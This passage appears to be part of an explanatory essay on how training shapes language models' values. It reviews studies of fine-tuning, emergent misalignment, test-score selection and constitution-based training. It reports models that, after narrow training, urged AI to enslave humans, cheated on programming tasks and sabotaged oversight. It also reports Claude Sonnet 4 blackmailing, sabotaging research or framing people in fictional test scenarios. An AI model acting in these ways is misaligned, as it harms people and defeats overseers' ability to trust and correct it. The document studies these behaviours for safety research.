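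Supervised fine-tuning changed these stated values quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, hardly made it more neutral but raised its support for immigration by 15 points. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in values was a by-product.

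Bhatia and colleagues report that the next stage, preference optimisation, made little further difference. They tried three common methods (PPO, DPO and SimPO) on two popular datasets. The table shows the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of a supportive answer for one of the datasets.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
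| Climate change | 20 | 1 | 27 |

Most of these changes are small, but a rise of 27 points is hard to call minimal. Values set early persisted in part because later training rarely favored different ones. In the popular datasets, the answers raters preferred and those they rejected usually differed in style but expressed much the same values.

To test how a model's values respond to a real challenge, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they rewarded support for immigration, support rose by 53 points under DPO and by 15 under SimPO, but not at all under PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. When they rewarded opposition, which the fine-tuned model had rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it.

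Values learned early in training therefore persist somewhat, but how much depends on the method and data used in later training. In this respect, they resemble values from a person's upbringing more than an inherited drive. The study measured only what the models wrote, and a model trained on cautious answers may sound neutral because it has learned to avoid taking sides.

### Emergent misalignment

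Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far outside that task. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0 per cent before training. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

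In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers were scored and it had no examples to copy. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models with narrow training on medicine, finance or sports gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 per cent of unrelated prompts. These rates aren't directly comparable with Betley's because the questions were different.

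The best explanation so far involves characters that models learn from text. Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o's internal activity for patterns that became stronger after the bad training. One, which they call the toxic persona, is normally active when the model processes the speech of morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns in four other models to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant structure is present in a model before any narrow training, so the training probably draws on it rather than creating it.

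A simplified calculation shows why training a language model on bad advice about cars might make it answer like a villain. Suppose that before this training, the chance that an answer comes from a villain is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it comes from an assistant who is bad only about cars is 1 in 100,000. Both give bad advice about cars 90 per cent of the time, while an ordinary assistant does so 1 per cent of the time. If training shifts these chances as evidence would, two pieces of bad advice raise the chance of a villain from 0.1 to about 88 per cent. The assistant who is bad only about cars would explain the advice equally well, but remains a hundred times less likely than the villain because such characters are rarer in human writing.

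The calculation also explains why the effect is easy to reverse. Two pieces of good advice would bring the ordinary assistant back to about 92 per cent. Real training takes far more than two examples, but Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that 6,000 insecure ones had caused. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the model retrained on it remained more likely to write insecure code.

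In emergent misalignment, the model's hostility to humans was clearly a by-product of training that selected for bad advice. It emerged without any increase in ability. The model's dispositions themselves changed, unlike people's drives in the condom example.

Models with earlier safety training became about as misaligned as models without it after supervised fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning the models without it were substantially more misaligned. Tests can also miss the early stages of such a change. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona was already more active, but the models still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also passed this test, even though it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

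### Repeated selection on test scores

Companies tend to keep the models that do well in tests and reuse their data and design in later ones. If repeated over many generations, this amounts to a kind of selection. Eicher (2026) simulated this process with populations of imaginary models in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*.

Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers attached to it. One is how much the belief improves the model's score on an alignment test, and the other is its true value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value. If both numbers follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and ρ is the correlation between them, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

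1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 25 per cent when the test is unrelated to true value, about 10 per cent when ρ is 0.8, and none when ρ is 1. Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation. Under the strongest selection in the basic simulation, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another leaves about 4.5 times as many copies.

About 35 per cent of beliefs were deceptive at the end when the test was uninformative, and none were when it was perfect. Even at a correlation of 0.8, deceptive beliefs could spread to every remaining model, though the outcome varied from run to run. Stronger selection mainly made populations settle sooner and had little effect on how many deceptive beliefs they ended up with.

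Good as the test is, it lets harmful beliefs through because it selects whole models rather than individual beliefs. When ρ is 0.8, a belief that scores 1 on the test has about a 9 per cent chance of being harmful, and one that scores 2 has only a 0.4 per cent chance. Keeping only the highest-scoring beliefs would therefore remove nearly all the deceptive ones. But a model with nine excellent beliefs and one deceptive belief can outscore a model with ten mediocre ones, and all ten of its beliefs then spread together.

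Eicher also tried a version in which beliefs came from three clusters, one beneficial, one neutral and one deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, about 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Some of this rise may come from how Eicher counts deceptive beliefs, because beliefs in the neutral cluster have an average true value only slightly above zero, so many of them probably count as deceptive too.

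When random changes could introduce new beliefs, selection raised scores much more. Under strong selection, the average score reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without such changes. The average true value did not improve, and it was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058). The fourth view, that selection keeps values close to what is rewarded, was true here, but the test score was what was rewarded.

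Eicher then looked for remedies. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 when used alone. Making the score track true value more closely over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores, which a company might be reluctant to accept. Combining both measures with random changes reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with no significant loss in test scores.

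The simulation contains no language models, and real beliefs are not independent items with fixed values. The simulation shows how a good test could still let harmful traits spread, but not how often this happens. Unlike natural selection, companies can also discard a high-scoring model if they discover something wrong with it by other means.

### Prohibitions and reasons

Developers who want a model's values to survive new situations and further training can give it firm prohibitions, or teach it principles and the reasons for them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) does both. It generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, but it includes a few things that Claude, the company's model, should never do, such as helping to make bioweapons (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026). Anthropic also explains the reasons for these hard constraints,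 because it wants Claude to understand them and ideally agree.

The case for flat prohibitions is strongest where a mistake would be catastrophic. As with the suspicious fruit, the worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the smaller the risk that justifies refusing. If granting a harmful request is ten million times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is more than about one in ten million. No model can judge a stranger's intentions that accurately, so little is lost by refusing every time. If granting a harmful request is only nine times as bad, the model should accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. Judgement works better than a flat prohibition in that case, because a model that refused everything remotely suspicious would be useless.

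Prohibitions may also be harder to argue away. Dale and Saad warned that a capable system could encounter a persuasive argument that undermines its values. A model that refuses to help with bioweapons only because it accepts a certain argument might stop refusing if it encountered a better counterargument, whereas a flat rule does not depend on which argument is stronger. But a rule can fail in an unforeseen situation where a principle can still give guidance.

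Experiments at Anthropic suggest that a model's good conduct generalizes better when its training examples include reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced misconduct only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent.

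The most efficient training data looked quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These conversations worked as well as the best set of direct examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

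This looks like the reverse of emergent misalignment, since training on good advice in one area improved conduct in another. The character a model plays may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on the character called Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of this material targeted blackmail.

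The experiments compared good actions alone with good actions plus reasons, so they don't show that reasons work better than prohibitions. The examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways, since the researchers produced them by instructing the model to be honest, open and respectful of rules. The gains persisted when Kutasov and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Emergent misalignment gives grounds to doubt that the same values would survive a harder test, in which training rewarded the opposite.

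A hard constraint resembles purity when people treat purity as a flat prohibition, and an explained principle resembles care when people weigh how many victims an action would have. These are only analogies. The ban on helping with bioweapons has the form of a purity rule, but it exists to prevent deaths, which is a concern of care, and it doesn't depend on disgust or on any history of avoiding disease. The evidence that purity is especially stable in people is also weak. Developers therefore can't predict from the human case which rules will last, and have to train a model further to see which ones it still follows.
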